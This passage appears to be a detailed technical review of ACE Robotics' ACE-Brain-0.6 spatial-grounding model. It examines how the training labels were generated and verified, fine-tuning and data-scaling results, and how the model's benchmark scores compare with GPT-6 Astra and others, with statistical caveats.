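The simplest question from the kitchen frame is "Point to the red mug." Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and the mug's box runs from pixel (448, 324) to pixel (576, 468). The centre of the box is at (512, 396), which is 40% of the way across the image and 55% of the way down. On the model's scale of 0 to 1,000, the answer is (400, 550).

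The pipeline asks a counting question, such as "How many white mugs are there?", only when every instance of the object has a label. If an annotator marked only the front three of ten glasses in a photograph of a shelf, each label would be correct and could support a pointing question. But a counting question with the answer "3" would teach the model to count only the most prominent glasses. In the kitchen frame, both white mugs have boxes, so the pipeline can produce the question with the answer "2".

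The third question, "Point to the teapot," refers to an object that isn't in the image, so the right answer is "none". Without such questions, a model could learn that every request has a target, and it would point at the kettle. The pipeline checks the name against the image's vocabulary first, because a name picked at random might belong to an object that is present. Pairing "chopping board" with "none", for example, would train the model to overlook a board in plain view. "Teapot" is not in the vocabulary, so the question goes into the training data.

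Carion and colleagues' experiments suggest that questions about absent things are useful in training, because a model doesn't seem to learn to recognize absence just by learning to locate things. They trained versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of "hard negatives", phrases for things that are absent but easy to confuse with something in the image. Going from no hard negatives to 30 per image raised the model's score for telling whether a thing was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Its score for locating things that were present hardly changed, going from 62.4 to 62.8.

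Answers to free-space questions claim only that a region of the 2D image is empty. In the kitchen frame, the bare counter to the left of the kettle and the tiled wall above it are both empty. If the labels treated every empty region as a place to put something down, the model could learn that any plain surface, even a wall, can hold a plate. Claiming only that the region is empty keeps the label true, but it doesn't teach the model to tell a counter from a wall, which limits how well the model handles placement.

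The pipeline generates many questions from templates, which are fixed wordings with blanks for object names. Under the last rule, no form of answer may account for more than 70% of the questions from a template. Suppose 95% of the questions that begin "Point to the" had a point as their answer and 5% had "none". A model that never answered "none" would be right 95% of the time, so training would do little to teach it to recognize when an object is missing. The 70% limit still allows considerable imbalance, but the same model would be wrong on at least 30% of these questions.

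### What "verifiable" leaves open

These rules check answers against labels. AI models produce the labels for the robot recordings, so an answer can pass every check and still be wrong.

Suppose the kitchen counter had a third white mug, half hidden behind the kettle, and Grounding DINO missed it. The name-correcting branch of SAM 3 cannot add a box, and the VLM at the end can only remove boxes. The labels would still indicate that every white mug has a box, so the pipeline would ask for a count and record "2" as the correct answer. Questions about absent objects can have the same problem. If the VLM leaves the chopping board off its list and no later step restores it, "none" looks like a valid answer to a question about the board.

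Several models checking each other's work should catch more errors than one model alone, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Some overlap seems likely. Liu and colleagues found that Grounding DINO is weaker on rare objects. On a test with more than a thousand categories, their smaller model scored 32.7 for common ones and 18.1 for rare ones. They suspected that this weakness is typical of detectors based on DETR, the design Grounding DINO uses. SAM 3's detector is also based on DETR, although Carion and colleagues trained it on far more varied data, with about four million different phrases. A VLM also both writes the list of objects and checks the boxes. If it mistakes a ladle for a spoon when it writes the list, it may well accept a box labelled "spoon" later.

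Grounding DINO also draws boxes around things that are not there, a problem that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Carion and colleagues tested its smaller version on their own benchmark, which includes many phrases for absent objects and penalises a model for "finding" them. It scored 3.4, against 55.7 for SAM 3 and 74.0 for people. The gap was much smaller on COCO, a standard test with 80 common kinds of object, where it scored 45.7 and SAM 3 scored 56.4. The 3.4 probably overstates the problem for ACE Robotics, because its pipeline uses Grounding DINO only to locate objects that a VLM has already listed. But if the VLM lists a teapot that isn't there, Grounding DINO may well draw a box for it.

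The best evidence that a pipeline of this kind can work comes from SAM 3, for which Carion and colleagues also had models propose training labels and other models check them. Adding AI checkers to SAM 3 itself raised its score on their benchmark from 54.0 to 62.3, about half the way to the human score of 72.8. In another experiment, they kept food and drink out of the training data, then added it back with different kinds of labels. Unchecked labels helped only a little, but labels that AI models had made and checked eventually did about as well as those that people had helped to make.

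Their checkers had advantages, however. Carion and colleagues trained them on millions of human judgements and gave them two separate jobs. One checked whether each outline was good, and the other checked whether any matching object still lacked an outline. If one did, a person could add it. ACE Robotics' final check resembles only the first job, but the hidden mug is the kind of problem the second is meant to catch. The completeness checker also adapted less well to unfamiliar types of image. It usually did worse than people until it had seen a few thousand examples, whereas the outline checker was typically as good as people from the start. Frames from robot recordings, with their wrist cameras and grippers, could well count as unfamiliar.

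Even good AI checkers disagree with people fairly often. Carion and colleagues compared theirs with the majority view of several annotators. The checkers agreed with that view 78% of the time on outlines and 81% on completeness, while individual human annotators agreed with it 75% and 82% of the time. Many of the disputed cases are ambiguous, such as whether a mirror includes its frame, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of such labels are wrong. But they do show that a checker's approval is weaker evidence than the word "verified" suggests.

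*ACE-Brain-0.6* gives no accuracy figure for its training labels. Such a figure would be especially useful for the counting questions, because a count depends on several labels at once. For example, if each object had a 95% chance of a correct label and the errors were independent, all the labels would be correct about 86% of the time for three objects and about 60% of the time for ten.

The team could measure this by running the pipeline on the RobotGrounding images and comparing its boxes with the hand-drawn ones. This would show how often it misses an object, misnames one or draws a box in the wrong place. The current evidence for the labels is indirect. A model trained on them does well on tests that people labelled, which would be unlikely if the labels were mostly wrong. That result doesn't show which types of question have the most errors.

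### Test images and the size of the dataset

A model trained on a test's images may score well without having learned the skill, so ACE Robotics excludes the images of all eight of its tests from the training data. For RobotGrounding, the team left out whole recordings. This is a sensible precaution with video, because a frame from half a second earlier would show almost the same scene and reveal the answer. But the training data may still include other recordings from the same laboratories, with the same tables, robots and objects. If so, parts of RobotGrounding will resemble ACE-Brain-0.6's training data more closely than that of the models it is compared with.

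The finished dataset grew between the launch and the technical report:

| | Launch version | Report version |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | about 1 million | about 1.54 million |
| Question-answer pairs | 2.7 million | 3.41 million |
| Images | 940,000 different images | 1.39 million image paths |

A sample is one or more images with a conversation about them, which can contain several question-answer pairs. The launch version has 1.1 million samples, according to the API announcement from 爱范儿, so "about 1 million" is rounded. The two image counts may not be directly comparable, because an image path is a file's location, and two copies of the same picture in different folders would have two paths.

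ACE Robotics' images are more varied than the number of questions would suggest. There are only about two and a half question-answer pairs per image path, whereas Deitke and colleagues' annotators produced about ten pairs of questions and points per image. Automatic labelling makes it practical to use so many images, since each new one takes some computing time instead of an annotator's attention.

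The samples added after the launch also contain fewer questions on average than the earlier ones. The launch version had about 2.5 pairs per sample, using the more precise figure of 1.1 million samples. The update added roughly 440,000 samples and about 710,000 pairs, or 1.6 per sample. This increased the number of samples by 40% and the number of questions by 26%.

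## Fine-tuning and the effect of more data

ACE Robotics trained its model several times on progressively larger versions of this dataset, keeping almost everything else the same. The runs therefore measure how much extra training data improves grounding, and give some evidence about which data are worth adding.

### How the training works

Qwen3.5-9B has two main parts. A vision encoder converts the image into numbers that describe its contents, and a language model uses those numbers and the question to write the answer. According to *ACE-Brain-0.6*, the team kept the encoder fixed during training and updated all the parameters of the language model. Training could therefore improve how the model uses visual information, but it could not make the encoder capture details it had missed before.

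Freezing the encoder saves memory and protects its general abilities, but other teams have trained theirs. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba robot model that also starts from Qwen3.5-9B, with its encoder trained along with the rest. ACE Robotics reports no run with an unfrozen encoder, so it is unclear whether freezing reduced the model's accuracy, for instance on small objects.

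The language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few characters. During training, the model receives the images, the question and the correct answer up to some token, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that grows when the model gives the correct tokens little probability:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | images, question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

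Here yₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer, p is the probability the model gave that token, and N is the number of answer tokens. The sum leaves out the image and question tokens because the model does not need to learn to produce them. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce L.

This loss is an imperfect fit for coordinates because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the correct answer is (400, 550), the centre of a red mug. A model that leans towards (405, 550), which is still on the mug, can have the same loss as one that leans towards (905, 550), at the other end of the counter. *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for boxes that overlap the right area. Without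 that stage, the model, from the carmaker XPeng and several universities, scored 0.8 points lower on average across 34 tests. ACE Robotics doesn't use such a stage.

The average also runs over tokens, not questions, so an answer that lists fifteen points influences training much more than a "yes". Li and colleagues average the loss per sample, which limits this effect.

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, but ACE Robotics trains and tests it with this step turned off. Every answer follows an empty reasoning block of four tokens, which ACE Robotics excludes from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write them into its answers. Answering directly is quick, which is useful for a robot, but it could be less accurate when a description combines several relations, as many in RefSpatial do.

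The best evidence that skipping the reasoning does little harm is in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a SenseTime study that shares three authors with the ACE-Brain-0.6 report. On questions about relative direction, a model trained to answer directly scored 40.6, while three versions trained to reason in writing scored between 17.0 and 31.8. Those questions are about videos and their answers aren't points, so the result may not fully apply here.

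### The size of the run

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In ACE Robotics' runs, it rises to a peak of 1 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 50 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a hundredth of the peak. The team tried four peak values on an early version of the dataset and used the best one in every later run. If the best value depends on the amount of data, this choice favours the early versions of the dataset, so it should not exaggerate the benefit of more data.

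Each step processes 16 sequences of 16,384 tokens. A sample is usually much shorter than that, so the software packs several into one sequence and keeps them from influencing each other. One step covers about 140 samples, and the model sees each sample once. The size of the whole run follows from these figures:

- 1.54 million samples ÷ 140 samples per step = 11,000 steps
- 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 tokens per step
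- 11,000 × 262,144 ≈ 2.9 billion tokens

The total is an upper limit because packing can leave some space unused. Most of the tokens belong to images and questions, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. If the average answer were ten tokens long, the 3.41 million answers would contain 34 million tokens, just over 1% of the total.

Yu and colleagues used up to 221 billion tokens, about 75 times as many. They joined a separate vision encoder to a text-only language model, so their training had to teach many of the capabilities that Qwen3.5-9B already had.

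ACE Robotics describes a single training stage for all its types of question. Splitting the types across separate stages might help. *SpatialLadder* (2025) compares training orders for a smaller Qwen model. The model scored 43.9% on a test of spatial reasoning in video when it learned to locate objects first and to reason about space afterwards, and 40.7% when it learned both at once.

### Six times as much data

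ACE Robotics assembled its dataset in a series of releases. Each kept the earlier material and added new types of question or new kinds of image. For each release, the team trained a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B with the same settings, instead of continuing from the previous model. From the smallest release, with 0.26 million samples, to the largest, with 1.55 million, Avg-7 rose from 69.3 to 75.4. (The 1.55 million is the report version's dataset, which the same report elsewhere gives as 1.54 million.)

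*ACE-Brain-0.6* puts the trend at about 2.4 points per doubling of the data. The endpoints agree with this. The number of doublings between them is log₂(1.55 / 0.26) ≈ 2.58, and 6.1 points divided by 2.58 is 2.4. The launch version provides a point in between:

| Training data | Samples | Avg-7 | Trend from the smallest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0 | 65.72 | – |
| Smallest release | 0.26 million | 69.3 | 69.3 |
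| Launch version | 1.1 million | 74.53 | 74.3 |
| Report version | 1.54 million | 75.41 | 75.5 |

Because each doubling of the data brings a constant gain, each further point takes more samples than the last. The first 0.26 million samples brought 3.6 points, over a third of the total improvement on Qwen3.5-9B. Gaining another 2.4 points beyond the report version would take about 1.5 million more samples, and the next 2.4 points would take about 3 million more. On this trend, an Avg-7 of 80 would take nearly 6 million samples, though the trend may not last that long.

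The report also gives a correlation of 0.99 between Avg-7 and the logarithm of the number of samples, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Correlations this high are common in short series in which both quantities keep rising, and they do not rule out a curve that is starting to flatten.

The step from the launch version to the report version is the best evidence on whether gains from more data are flattening, but it is inconclusive. Avg-7 rose by 0.88 points while the number of samples grew by 0.49 doublings. That is 1.8 points per doubling, compared with 2.5 up to the launch version. However, the newer samples contain fewer questions each, so the dataset grew by only 0.34 doublings when counted in question-answer pairs, which gives a rate of 2.6.

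Most of that 0.88-point rise also comes from one small test, Where2Place, which has only 100 questions. Its score rose from the 76.55 that 周 reported at launch to 81.44, while the average of the other six tests rose by about 0.2 points. The claim that the data show "no sign of saturation" is fair, but the results from the largest dataset do little to support it.

The team trained for one pass over each release, so the number of training steps also grew with the data, from about 1,900 for the smallest release to 11,000 for the largest. The extra steps could explain part of the improvement, but a run the team made for a different purpose helps rule this out.

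### Coverage or volume

ACE Robotics attributes the improvement across the series mainly to coverage, meaning the range of question types, scenes and image sources, and much less to the number of examples. If that is right, the company has to find or create new kinds of data and can't rely on just running its pipeline on more robot recordings.

Every release in the main series increased both the amount and the variety of data, so the series cannot separate their effects, as *ACE-Brain-0.6* acknowledges. The team therefore made one control run, doubling the number of samples in an early release by drawing more from the same sources. This matched the size of the next release without adding any new task or type of image. The result was less than one point better than the early release and within one point of the next release, which had grown by adding new sources.

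The first of these results supports the company's position. On the overall trend, doubling the data should add 2.4 points, but more of the same data added less than one. The control run also had about twice as many training steps as the early release, so extra steps alone don't explain the trend either.

The second result is a problem for the company's conclusion. If more data from the same sources added less than one point, and new sources added less than one point beyond that, the next release gained less than two points in total. New sources may have contributed most of this gain, or less than half. For example, if the early release scored 70.0, the control run 70.9 and the next release 71.3, the scores would fit the published description, but the extra volume would have added more than the new sources.

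Differences this small could also be due to chance. If exactly one of two versions of the model were right on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their Avg-7 scores would be about 0.7 points, given the sizes of the seven tests, so a gap of less than a point would not be reliable. Training adds variation too, because the same data in a different order would produce a slightly different model. The team did not repeat the control run with other random seeds, which set details such as the data order, so the size of this variation is unknown.

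The rise of 6.1 points across the series is far too large to be noise of this kind. The control run is much weaker evidence. Volume alone is unlikely to have produced the trend, given that run, but it does not establish that coverage "contributes substantially more". 周 drew a more cautious conclusion from the launch figures, describing variety as an important factor alongside scale.

A stronger experiment would keep the number of samples fixed and change only which sources they come from. The team could draw half a million samples from all the sources in the final dataset and another half million from the early sources alone, then train several models on each set. Training would take about the same number of steps for both sets, so a consistent difference between the resulting models would most likely come from the sources.

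The company's other evidence comes from individual additions to the dataset. Adding more samples whose answers list many points did not improve the model on PointArena questions with many targets. This result doesn't show that new types of data would have done better. The labels may have been incomplete, or the frozen encoder may not separate crowded objects well enough. The team suspects that the answer format also matters. Numbering the points, as the Molmo models do, might make them easier to track, but the team has not published a comparison of the two formats.

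In another case, adding several thousand questions about where to place things did not change the model's placement accuracy. Five thousand samples would be about 0.3% of the dataset, so the addition may have been too small to have an effect.

One addition does support the coverage explanation. The largest gain on ShareRobot, which tests where a hand would touch an object, came with the release that introduced outlines of object parts chosen to match the verb in the question. These labels were of a new kind and taught almost exactly what the test measures. The example also suggests a narrower reading of "coverage", in which new data may raise Avg-7 mostly when they resemble questions in the seven tests. If so, a robot with different needs would benefit less from the same additions.

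### What other studies found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that more data improve spatial skills. They disagree about whether variety matters more than quantity, partly because they define variety differently.

Cai and colleagues come closest to ACE Robotics' view. They gathered about eight million samples for a family of models called SenseNova-SI, aiming to widen coverage instead of just adding volume. They focused especially on questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint, which earlier datasets had neglected. Scores rose steadily with more data, but the gains gradually shrank, and the team concluded that data alone are unlikely to bring models to human-level spatial intelligence. The shrinking gains don't necessarily contradict ACE Robotics' straight line, because its horizontal axis is logarithmic. If each doubling of the data adds the same gain, the gain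 per sample also shrinks.

SenseNova-SI also illustrates how much the type of data matters. In ACE Robotics' comparison, an eight-billion-parameter SenseNova-SI model scored only 46.31 on Avg-7, while ACE Robotics' own recipe reached 69.3 with 0.26 million samples. SenseNova-SI's training concentrated on spatial reasoning, such as judging distances and changes of viewpoint, while most of Avg-7 requires pointing. The two models also started from different bases, so the gap isn't due to the data alone. Even so, training on millions of spatial questions evidently did not make the SenseNova-SI model good at grounding.

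Some smaller experiments suggest the same. *OmniSpatial* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 6,900 varied, hand-curated samples raised a model's average score by 7.82 points, while 200,000 template-based samples raised it by 1.29. The smaller set had an advantage because it was made for the benchmark used in the test. Zhi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Reasoning in MLLMs through Programmatic Data Synthesis*, found large gains from a greater variety of scenes. They criticise templates for producing questions that all sound alike, which could also apply to ACE Robotics, whose pipeline writes questions from templates.

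The clearest counterexample is *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which covers a related skill, finding the button or field on a computer screen that an instruction refers to. The paper compares versions of a three-billion-parameter model trained with identical settings on 100,000, 350,000 and 700,000 instructions from a single dataset. Nearly every test score rose with the volume of data alone, without any new source or task, and one almost doubled, from 29.8 to 58.2.

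A likely explanation is that near-duplicates had been removed from this dataset, so more of it showed new screens and layouts. More samples from the same source can add variety if that source is varied. Robot recordings are much more repetitive, and ACE Robotics' control run may have gained little because its early sources had few new scenes left. If so, more data of a familiar type could still help, provided the scenes were new.

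Covering more types of question does not always help either. *SIMS-V* (Brown, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trained a video model on simulated scenes with two mixes of questions. One mix matched the range and proportions of question types in the test. The other had only three types, which were estimating distances, judging directions from a given viewpoint, and remembering the order in which objects appeared. The narrow mix did better at every size tried, from 1,000 to 25,000 examples. Training on counting questions alone even made the model worse at counting. These datasets are far smaller than ACE Robotics', and broad coverage may need more examples to help. But the result suggests that a few well-chosen types of question can provide most of the benefit, and that the number of types is a poor guide to a dataset's value.

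Yu and colleagues found that their model's grounding score rose steadily as training grew from 88 to 221 billion tokens. When they removed groups of tasks from the training mixture, no smaller mixture matched the full one on both robot handling and driving. These tests measure the model's contribution to action, so they do not show which task groups improved grounding.

More data can also fail to help when the training setup rewards a shortcut. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes robot policies trained on demonstrations to pick up objects. In scenes with fully random layouts, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not meaningfully improve one of the policies. In easier settings, the policies had relied mainly on where objects tended to be instead of following the instruction closely.

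Li and colleagues varied model size instead of the amount of data, training versions with 2, 9 and 122 billion parameters. RefSpatial scores rose from 58.5 to 67.2 and then 79.1. Larger models can evidently make better use of this kind of training, so ACE Robotics' choice of a 9B model may limit the gains from more data.

The team also argues that training on coordinates improves pointing more than increasing model size does, because its smallest model had a higher average on localization tests than the largest untuned Qwen3.5. That average depends heavily on tests the team wrote itself. The training made up for the difference in size on one public test, the pointing part of RoboSpatial, where the two models were level, but not on another, RefSpatial, where the Qwen model led 69.3 to 58.5.

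### The next model in the series

ACE Robotics published a successor on November 20, 2026. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also judges how far a task has progressed and what should happen next. The model again starts from Qwen3.5-9B, with the vision encoder frozen. Its Avg-7 is 75.90, compared with 75.41 for ACE-Brain-0.6.

Whether this continues the trend depends on how much more grounding data the new model had. The paper gives "3.5 million spatial-grounding samples" but does not specify whether a sample is one question-answer pair or can contain several. Its appendix breaks down a separate collection of about 3.7 million question-answer pairs about tasks, but does not explain how the grounding samples were counted. ACE-Brain-0.6 already had 3.41 million pairs, in 1.54 million samples, so the new model had about the same amount of data if the figure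 counts pairs, and more than twice as much if it counts samples.

If "samples" means the same as before, the grounding data more than doubled, and the earlier trend would predict an Avg-7 of about 78.2. The actual score is 2.3 points lower, which could mean that adding data is starting to help less. If the figure instead counts pairs, the grounding data grew by less than 3%, and the trend would predict about 75.5, slightly below the actual score.

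The number of training steps allows a rough check. In the 0.6 run, a sample took up at most about 1,870 tokens, and a pair about 840. The full 0.7 run had 5,253 more steps than a run on the task collection alone, enough for about 5.5 billion tokens. If all of those tokens had gone to the 3.5 million grounding samples, each would have had about 1,570. The real figure must be lower, since the full run also included some other data. Because 1,570 is between the two values from the 0.6 run, the check does not settle the question.

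Even with a clear unit, *ACE-Brain-0.7* would not be a clean test of the trend, because the team raised the peak learning rate by 40%, made each training step four times as large, and added about four million examples on tasks and progress. Any of these changes could have helped or hurt grounding. The 0.49-point gain is also small enough to be chance, with scores rising on five of the seven tests and falling on the other two. For a robot developer, the more useful result is that the model was trained on a large amount of new material without a drop in its average grounding score.

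## How the model scores against GPT-6 Astra and others

The report version of ACE-Brain-0.6 has an Avg-7 of 75.41, against 73.68 for GPT-6 Astra, the model that ACE Robotics set out to match. It beats Astra on four of the seven public tests and on RobotGrounding, the company's own test. The table below gives scores from *ACE-Brain-0.6* for these two models, the untuned Qwen3.5-9B, general-purpose models from Anthropic and Google, and the three rival embodied models with the highest averages.

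| Test | ACE-Brain-0.6 | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Embodied-R1.5-8B | PhysBrain 1.5-8B | RoboBrain 2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | 81.44 | 72.00 | 71.10 | 66.44 | 71.20 | 77.00 | 76.30 | 64.00 |
| PixMo-Count | 86.96 | 90.35 | 88.10 | 83.74 | 87.71 | 81.70 | 85.63 | 78.80 |
| RoboSpatial | 76.56 | 53.46 | 69.55 | 73.30 | 80.94 | 68.96 | 69.74 | 63.71 |
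| RefSpatial | 71.84 | 57.76 | 80.14 | 71.10 | 51.56 | 57.04 | 55.60 | 59.21 |
| PointArena | 74.13 | 68.33 | 75.36 | 61.20 | 66.40 | 71.38 | 69.86 | 59.27 |
| RoboAfford | 88.14 | 78.65 | 84.94 | 75.10 | 71.48 | 83.43 | 81.24 | 76.33 |
| ShareRobot | 48.82 | 39.47 | 46.60 | 40.20 | 29.53 | 37.21 | 33.47 | 56.24 |
| **Avg-7** | 75.41 | 65.72 | 73.68 | 67.30 | 65.55 | 68.10 | 67.41 | 65.37 |
| RobotGrounding | 93.42 | 86.70 | 91.10 | 90.89 | 78.51 | 75.24 | 87.05 | 81.35 |

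ACE-Brain-0.6's average comes from scoring consistently across tests. It has the best score of the 14 models in the full comparison on only two public tests, Where2Place and RoboAfford. But it comes second on four others and fourth on PixMo-Count, while most of its rivals do badly on at least one test. For example, Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score on RoboSpatial but one of the lowest on ShareRobot. Astra leads on RefSpatial and PointArena but comes sixth on Where2Place and RoboSpatial.

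ACE-Brain-0.6 leads the next best open embodied model, Embodied-R1.5-8B, by 7.3 points on Avg-7. Of these models, only RoboBrain 2.5-8B beats it on any of the eight tests, scoring 56.24 on ShareRobot. This is probably because an earlier paper in the RoboBrain series introduced ShareRobot, along with thousands of training images of the same kind.

The technical report calls ACE-Brain-0.6 the strongest open model of its size, but its comparison leaves out at least one serious competitor. GroundingPI, which Yu and colleagues published in September 2026, has only four billion parameters. Its team reports scores of 75.5 on the main part of RefSpatial and 73.8 on the free-space questions in RoboSpatial. ACE Robotics reports 74.0 and 62.3 for ACE-Brain-0.6. Each team tested its own model with its own software, so the scores don't establish which model is better, but they make it doubtful that ACE-Brain-0.6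 leads all small open models at pointing.

### From the launch to the technical report

At the launch on October 19, the company announced wins over Astra on six of eight tests, a claim that 周 and Gasgoo both put in their headlines. The technical report, dated two days later, shows wins on five of eight. The difference comes from the two versions of the model:

| Test | Launch version | Report version | GPT-6 Astra |
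|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | 76.55 | 81.44 | 71.10 |
| PixMo-Count | 89.41 | 86.96 | 88.10 |
| RoboSpatial | 74.82 | 76.56 | 69.55 |
| RefSpatial | not in the launch text | 71.84 | 80.14 |
| PointArena | not in the launch text | 74.13 | 75.36 |
| RoboAfford | 88.51 | 88.14 | 84.94 |
| ShareRobot | 49.70 | 48.82 | 46.60 |
| **Avg-7** | 74.53 | 75.41 | 73.68 |
| RobotGrounding | 94.13 | 93.42 | 91.10 |

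The headline number of wins fell from six to five because the launch version beat Astra on PixMo-Count and the report version narrowly lost. If the test set had 529 images, as the scores suggest, the launch version counted correctly in 473 of them, Astra in 466 and the report version in 460, which is 13 fewer than the launch version.

The launch text, which the news site ITBear reprinted in full, lists the six winning scores but omits those for RefSpatial and PointArena, the two tests the model lost. The model's average over seven tests was 74.53, for a total of 521.7 points. The five of these tests with published scores add up to 379.0, which leaves 142.7 for the other two. Astra's total for the same two is 155.5, so the launch version was about 12.8 points behind. How much of that came from each test is unknown. In the report version, the combined deficit is 9.5 points, including 8.3 on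 RefSpatial.

More training data improved the model's scores on only some tests. Of the six tests with published scores for both versions, the model scored lower on four (PixMo-Count, RoboAfford, ShareRobot and RobotGrounding), though most of these drops are small enough to be due to chance. Avg-7 still rose because Where2Place went up by 4.9 points, RoboSpatial by 1.7, and the two unpublished scores by a combined 3.3.

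The company's API announcement at the end of October mixes the two sets of results. As published by 爱范儿 and 财经网, it opens with the earlier six wins over Astra and then gives the new average of 75.41. Each figure is correct, but for a different version of the model. A developer could easily conclude that the model behind the API beats Astra on six tests, when the version with that average beats it on five. 钛媒体's *大晓机器人推出具身空间智能API，七项评测均分超GPT-6 Astra*, a short notice about the API, avoids the problem by giving only the average, which it attributes to the company.

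### The size of the lead

The lead of 1.73 points is the average of seven gaps, ranging from 10.34 points in favour of ACE-Brain-0.6 to 8.30 points in favour of Astra. The next table lists each gap with its estimated standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the test had used a different set of similar questions. The last column gives the average lead without that row's test.

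| Test | Questions | Gap to Astra | Standard error | Lead on the other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | 100 | +10.34 | 6.0 | 0.29 |
| PixMo-Count | 529 | −1.14 | 2.0 | 2.21 |
| RoboSpatial | 350 | +7.01 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| RefSpatial | 277 | −8.30 | 3.6 | 3.40 |
| PointArena | 982 | −1.23 | 2.0 | 2.22 |
| RoboAfford | 338 | +3.20 | 2.6 | 1.48 |
| ShareRobot | 522 | +2.22 | 3.1 | 1.65 |

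The lead almost disappears without Where2Place, falling to 0.29 points, and nearly doubles without RefSpatial. Where2Place warrants particular caution because RoboAfford reuses its questions, so Avg-7 counts them twice. Dropping Where2Place leaves them in the average once. Giving every question equal weight, instead of every test, produces a lead of about 0.5 points, because PointArena, the largest test, then counts for much more and Where2Place for much less.

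Where2Place also has the least certain gap, since it has the fewest questions. For a test on which two models score p₁ and p₂ over n questions, the standard error of the gap is at most about

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With scores of 0.814 and 0.711 on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.060, or 6.0 points. The gap of 10.34 points is 1.7 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 22 points. On this estimate, the test alone cannot rule out that the two models are equally good at finding free space.

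The estimate rests on three assumptions. The first is that the 100 images are a random sample of the scenes of interest, which is doubtful for any hand-made test. The second is that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. A model can get partial credit when only some of its points fall in the correct area, which makes the true standard error a little smaller. The third, which has the largest effect, is that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. They probably aren't, because an ambiguous instruction or a cluttered photograph is likely to cause trouble for both. If exactly one model were right on 20 of the 100 images, the standard error would fall to 4.4 points and the gap would be fairly convincing. The gap would be statistically significant by the usual threshold if that count were below about 29. ACE Robotics could check this from the individual answers, which it has not published.

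The same formula gives the standard errors for the other tests. The gaps on RoboSpatial and RefSpatial are each slightly more than twice their standard error, so each model probably has a real advantage on one of the two tests. The other four gaps are too small to interpret with confidence.

The standard error of the lead on Avg-7 is about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 4.3. Mistakes that both models make would narrow that interval, and the overlap between Where2Place and RoboAfford would widen it. The data are therefore consistent with either a small real advantage for ACE-Brain-0.6 or none. When discussing the average, the technical report uses "matches", which is a better word than "outperforms".

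One of Astra's scores may also be too low. The report lists Astra's overall RoboSpatial score as 69.55, but Astra's scores on the test's three question types work out to about 71.8. The same calculation for ACE-Brain-0.6 gives exactly its reported overall score. Astra's figures may come from two different runs, or one of them may be a mistake. With 71.8, ACE-Brain-0.6's lead on Avg-7 would be 1.4 points instead of 1.7, and if Where2Place were also excluded, Astra would be slightly ahead.

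Even if the lead is real, it may not last, because general-purpose models are improving quickly at grounding. In the same comparison, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 has an Avg-7 of 60.28, which is 13.4 points below Astra. A further gain one-eighth that size would match ACE-Brain-0.6.

### What fine-tuning added

The improvement over Qwen3.5-9B is much clearer than the lead over Astra. Fine-tuning raised Avg-7 from 65.72 to 75.41, a gain of almost ten points that is far outside the sampling error. It consists of the following changes:

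- RoboSpatial: +23.1
- RefSpatial: +14.1
- RoboAfford: +9.5
- Where2Place: +9.4
- ShareRobot: +9.4
- PointArena: +5.8
- PixMo-Count: −3.4

Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B already scored slightly higher than Astra on Where2Place (72.00 against 71.10) and PixMo-Count (90.35 against 88.10). Fine-tuning greatly increased the lead on Where2Place, but the model fell behind Astra on PixMo-Count. The fine-tuned model also beat Astra on RoboSpatial, RoboAfford and ShareRobot, where Qwen3.5-9B had not.

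The drop in counting matters because ACE Robotics lists counting among the model's four main abilities. The score fell from 90.35 before training to 89.41 after about 1 million samples and 86.96 after 1.54 million. Two drops are too few to establish a trend, and the first amounts to only about five images. But incomplete labels in the training data could cause a decline like this.

RoboSpatial accounts for a third of the total gain, and part of that third may have little to do with perception. Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B on the RoboSpatial questions that require a point in free space, and it scored 60.7. If it did as well on those questions in ACE Robotics' test, its overall score of 53.46 would mean that it got only about half of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than chance. A model that can find free space reasonably well should do better than chance at judging whether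 a mug is to the left of a laptop. Perhaps the untuned model had trouble with the wording of the questions or with answering in a single word, and training fixed that. Or the two teams' set-ups may differ too much for the 60.7 to carry over. ACE Robotics could settle the matter by publishing the untuned model's scores for each type of question.

Fine-tuning raised the model's RobotGrounding score from 86.70 to 93.42. The model leads Astra on this benchmark by 2.3 points. If the 14 groups of questions were equally large, the standard error of that lead would be about 0.7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true error is larger because some groups are small.

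Beating Astra on RobotGrounding does not, however, show that a small model has caught up with it in general. Qwen3-VL-8B, an older general-purpose model that ACE Robotics did not tune, also beats Astra on this test, by 92.02 to 91.10, yet its Avg-7 is only 62.61, eleven points below Astra's. RobotGrounding evidently tests a different mix of skills from the public tests, or is easy enough that many good models score close together near the top.

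### Conditions of the comparison

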